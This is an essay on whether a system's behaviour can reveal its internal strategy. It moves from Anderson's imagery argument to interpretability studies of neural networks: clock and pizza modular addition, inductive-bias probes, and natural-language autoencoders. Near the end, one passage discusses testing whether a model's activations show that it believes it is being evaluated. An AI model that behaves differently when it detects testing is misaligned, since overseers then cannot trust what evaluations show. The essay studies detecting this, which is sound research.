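Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour may not show which strategy it uses. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store a mental image as something like a picture or as a set of propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour couldn't settle the question. A theory of how people store information predicts nothing without a theory of the processes that use it, so two theories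 that differ about storage can predict the same behaviour if they also differ about those processes.

His proof splits thinking into three steps. A process E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms the representation, and D turns the result into a response. Now suppose that a function *f* translates every representation into some other format, and *f*⁻¹ translates it back without loss. A rival system could store everything in the new format and use these processes:

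- T\* translates the representation back, applies T, and translates the result into the new format.
- D\* translates the representation back and applies D.

The rival gives the same response to every stimulus, although it stores everything differently.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. People take longer when the letter is tilted further, which suggests that they rotate a picture of it in their heads. A picture model would store the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, rotate the grid a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored letter. Anderson's propositional model stores statements about the letter's lines, lengths and angles, and changes the stated angle a few degrees at a time. Both models take the same number of steps, so they can predict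 the same delays as well as the same answers.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. He argued that Anderson had wrongly assumed, among other things, that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The objection matters when one format discards information. A system that stored the positions of a letter's lines but not their thickness couldn't tell a thin R from a thick one, and no later process could restore the difference. Tests can therefore show which distinctions a system keeps. But Anderson's proof already excludes formats that lose distinctions, and behaviour still can't decide between the remaining ones. Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and another critic, Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

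Timing offers a better way to resist the argument. Anderson's rival theory matches the delays only if each of its steps takes as long as the step it replaces, and he had to assume that this was possible. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that Pylyshyn considered the main way to choose between such theories to be "relative complexity evidence", which is evidence about which problems take more time or effort. For example, an adding machine that counts upwards takes longer to add 50 and 40 than to add 5 and 4, but one that looks up stored sums needn't. If a theory specifies the speed of each step in advance, nobody can adjust the speeds afterwards to fit the results.

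Language models provide less of this evidence than people do. A standard network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard, so when a model answers without writing out its reasoning, researchers can learn little from its response time. They can count the reasoning steps a model does write, but those steps may not show how it reached its answer.

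Anderson also considered whether simplicity or efficiency could show which format the mind uses, but found that they favoured different answers. A single format for words and pictures would be simpler. But programmers had found that lists, grids and strings of text each suited different jobs, which suggests that an efficient mind would use at least three formats. He concluded that only decisive physiological evidence could establish the format, and he doubted that anyone would get it soon. Researchers can get more direct evidence about a neural network, because they can inspect and alter every number in it.

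### The clock and the pizza

Neural networks can learn different procedures for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The task used 59 numbers instead of 12, and the networks learned to represent them as points on a circle.

Some networks used what the researchers call the clock algorithm:

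1. Turn each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same position as 30°.
3. Read off the number at that position, which is 1.

Other networks used the pizza algorithm, which works inside the circle:

1. Mark the two numbers on the rim.
2. Find the point halfway between them.
3. Work out which line through the centre that point lies on, and give the answer that belongs to the line.

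The halfway point between 10 and 3 lies on the line from midway between 12 and 1 to midway between 6 and 7. The same is true of 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and 4 and 9, which also add up to 1 on a clock. Pairs with a different total have a different line. The lines cross at the centre and divide the circle into thin slices.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, even though one adds up to 8 and the other to 10. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still more likely to produce errors. The networks reduce these errors by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair far apart on one circle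 may be close together on another.

This weakness shows up in the score that a network gives to the right answer. On a single circle, the pizza algorithm multiplies that score by |cos(180° × *d* / *p*)|, where *d* is the difference between the two inputs and *p* is how many numbers there are. On a 12-hour clock, this multiplier is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, while the clock algorithm has no such multiplier.

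Zhong and colleagues compared one network of each kind:

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance: 0 if the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, near 1 if it hardly depends on it | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry: how similarly the scores respond to small changes in either input's internal representation | 99.4% | 33.4% |
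| Accuracy when the researchers kept only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first measurement uses only the network's outputs, so anyone who can see the scores could make it. The other two require access to the network's internal numbers.

The researchers also took single circles from the pizza network and tried to predict its scores with each algorithm's formula. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who had considered only the clock algorithm might have accepted 75% as a good result.

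Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used neither algorithm. How one network adds is therefore weak evidence of how a similar network adds.

Whether these are different strategies depends on the level of description, so two researchers could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether the networks share a strategy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial clues. For example, if an hour leaves remainder 1 when divided by both 3 and 4, it must be 1 o'clock. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced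 answers, and the groups together pick out one answer.

### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and further learning

Anderson's mimicry is guaranteed only when someone can redesign the rival after seeing the results. Most strategies that researchers actually propose differ in at least some of their predictions. An explanation of a system's answers also has to fit its errors. The pizza algorithm, for example, predicts which sums a system using it is most likely to get wrong. Unfamiliar inputs can also distinguish strategies that give the same answers to familiar ones, as the negated film reviews did.

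A researcher can run out of new inputs to test and errors to study. A network that adds two numbers from a set of 59 has only 3,481 possible problems to solve, so a researcher could test them all, and the network might get every one right. The researcher could still train the network on a related task and see what it learned.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned anything like Isaac Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler had already found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and could also be used to calculate things that Kepler's couldn't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet.

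A model trained on positions from 10 million simulated solar systems predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). It was then trained further on the force acting on each planet. When given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. In Newton's law, force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found that the predicted force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Five samples produced five different formulas, all nonsense. For a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the program found Newton's law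 every time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around the sun, and the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. A network that receives only positions may therefore have little information about one of the masses in the formula, while the comparison model was given both. This lack of information doesn't explain the poor results for our own solar system, because the force on any one planet depends only on its position relative to the sun.

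### The inductive-bias probe

The general form of this test is the inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some rules over others when learning from a few examples. If a network has learned to think of an Othello game in terms of the board, it should find it natural to learn new rules about the board. Many different sequences of moves lead to the same board, so the researchers can test this as follows:

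1. Give every possible board a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Train the network briefly on a few games with these labels.
3. Have it predict the labels of other games.
4. Repeat many times with new random labels.
5. Check whether games that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and whether games that lead to different boards tend to get different ones.

The probe needs both checks, because a network that always predicted 0 would pass the same-board check perfectly. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because the labels are random and those on some boards can't be used to predict those on others.

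A transformer trained on Othello moves had a legal top choice of move about 90% of the time, but its training hadn't made it more likely to generalise from the board. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The networks seem to have generalised partly from the set of legal next moves. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. A network trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right moves. Training a network to predict moves puts little pressure on it to represent more than which moves are legal.

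A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. It shows that brief extra training didn't build on the board, but the network may still have used the board when it predicted moves. The result also depends on the method of extra training, and outsiders can't always train a company's model. Published criticism has been mild. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the orbit result but says the reason for the failure remains unclear. It also describes the result as showing that forces don't emerge in the network's internal representations. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the probe measures only what the network does after extra training.

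Not every network fails this way. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design, recovered his law of gravity from orbits.

### What altering activations adds

Changing an activation tests a step in the middle of the process, which no change to the input can isolate. Tracing activations revealed Claude's two paths for addition, and replacing the Texas features with California features gave evidence that the Texas features helped produce Claude's original answer.

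The evidence still depends on a description of what the researchers altered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the Texas features came from a substitute network, which Anthropic trained to imitate Claude in a more readable form. The substitute could match Claude's outputs without working the same way inside. The experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers observed the effect of the change in Claude itself. Tracing each prompt also takes a lot of human work, so people look for less laborious ways to describe activations.

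Natural-language autoencoders are one such method. One network describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards them for rebuilding it accurately, and Anthropic's versions recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. Šekrst and Geld argue that this training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and in earlier tests the descriptions didn't help predictors.

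Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second network may need only the first part to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the network might reconstruct the activation just as accurately. The description would then identify the activation but give a false account of what it does.

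Anthropic's own checks provide some support for this argument. When the researchers removed individual claims about the input text, true claims mattered more for rebuilding the activation than false ones. But false claims on a related subject mattered more than false claims on an unrelated one, as we would expect if the training rewards closeness more than truth. These trends were noisy, and none of the claims concerned the model's reasoning, so the checks don't directly test the kind of claim in Šekrst and Geld's example.

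Altering the activation would test the claim about softening bad news, but such tests can leave open what the altered state is. In one experiment, researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations, and its answers changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affects the choice, but note that this state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers. Anderson's problem therefore applies to activations as well as behaviour.

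Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about claims that a model believes it is being tested, because the relevant activations might respond to artificial-looking prompts. They are right that reconstruction alone can't settle this, but it seems possible to settle it with an experiment. Researchers could write a natural-looking prompt that openly says it is a test, and an artificial-looking one with convincing evidence of a real user. If the activations follow the style of the prompt and not the evidence about testing, "belief" is the wrong description.

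### Are equally good predictors equally useful?

Anderson was inclined to think that psychologists should build a model that fits the data and not worry about rivals that make the same predictions. Such a model can still fail, and if it does, all its exact equivalents fail too. This approach would be sensible for the programs fitted to rock-paper-scissors, and it's clearly right for someone who only wants to predict how a classifier will label ordinary film reviews.

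The argument requires the two models to agree on everything that matters to the user, which is much more than agreeing on the tests so far. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws make almost the same predictions for a planet that orbits alone. If a second large planet pulls on it, the ellipses become inaccurate, but Newton's laws still work. A user who expects to deal only with planets that orbit alone can choose either.

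Two accounts of a system can also predict the same output for every possible input but differ about what happens when someone modifies the system. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in networks that do modular addition, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two inputs differed by certain amounts. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs. A table of the original networks' answers would predict those answers perfectly, but an engineer who wanted to shrink a network couldn't use it to predict these failures.

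Retraining causes the same difficulty. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict moves along a line with five positions. All five always chose legal moves, but on the two checks a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an older recurrent design scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, networks with better probe scores also learned new tasks better, such as judging which player had more pieces. An engineer comparing the networks only by their legal moves would have had no reason to prefer the one that learns the next task better.
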